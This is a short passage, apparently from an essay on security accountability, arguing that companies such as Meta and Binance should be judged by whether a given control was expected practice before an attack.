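A fairer test is whether a company should have had the control, given what was known before the attack. Meta should have, because checking that a password reset goes to the account's own address was normal practice long before AI assistants. It is harder to judge from outside whether Binance should have foreseen needing a quick way to cancel rights over a wallet.
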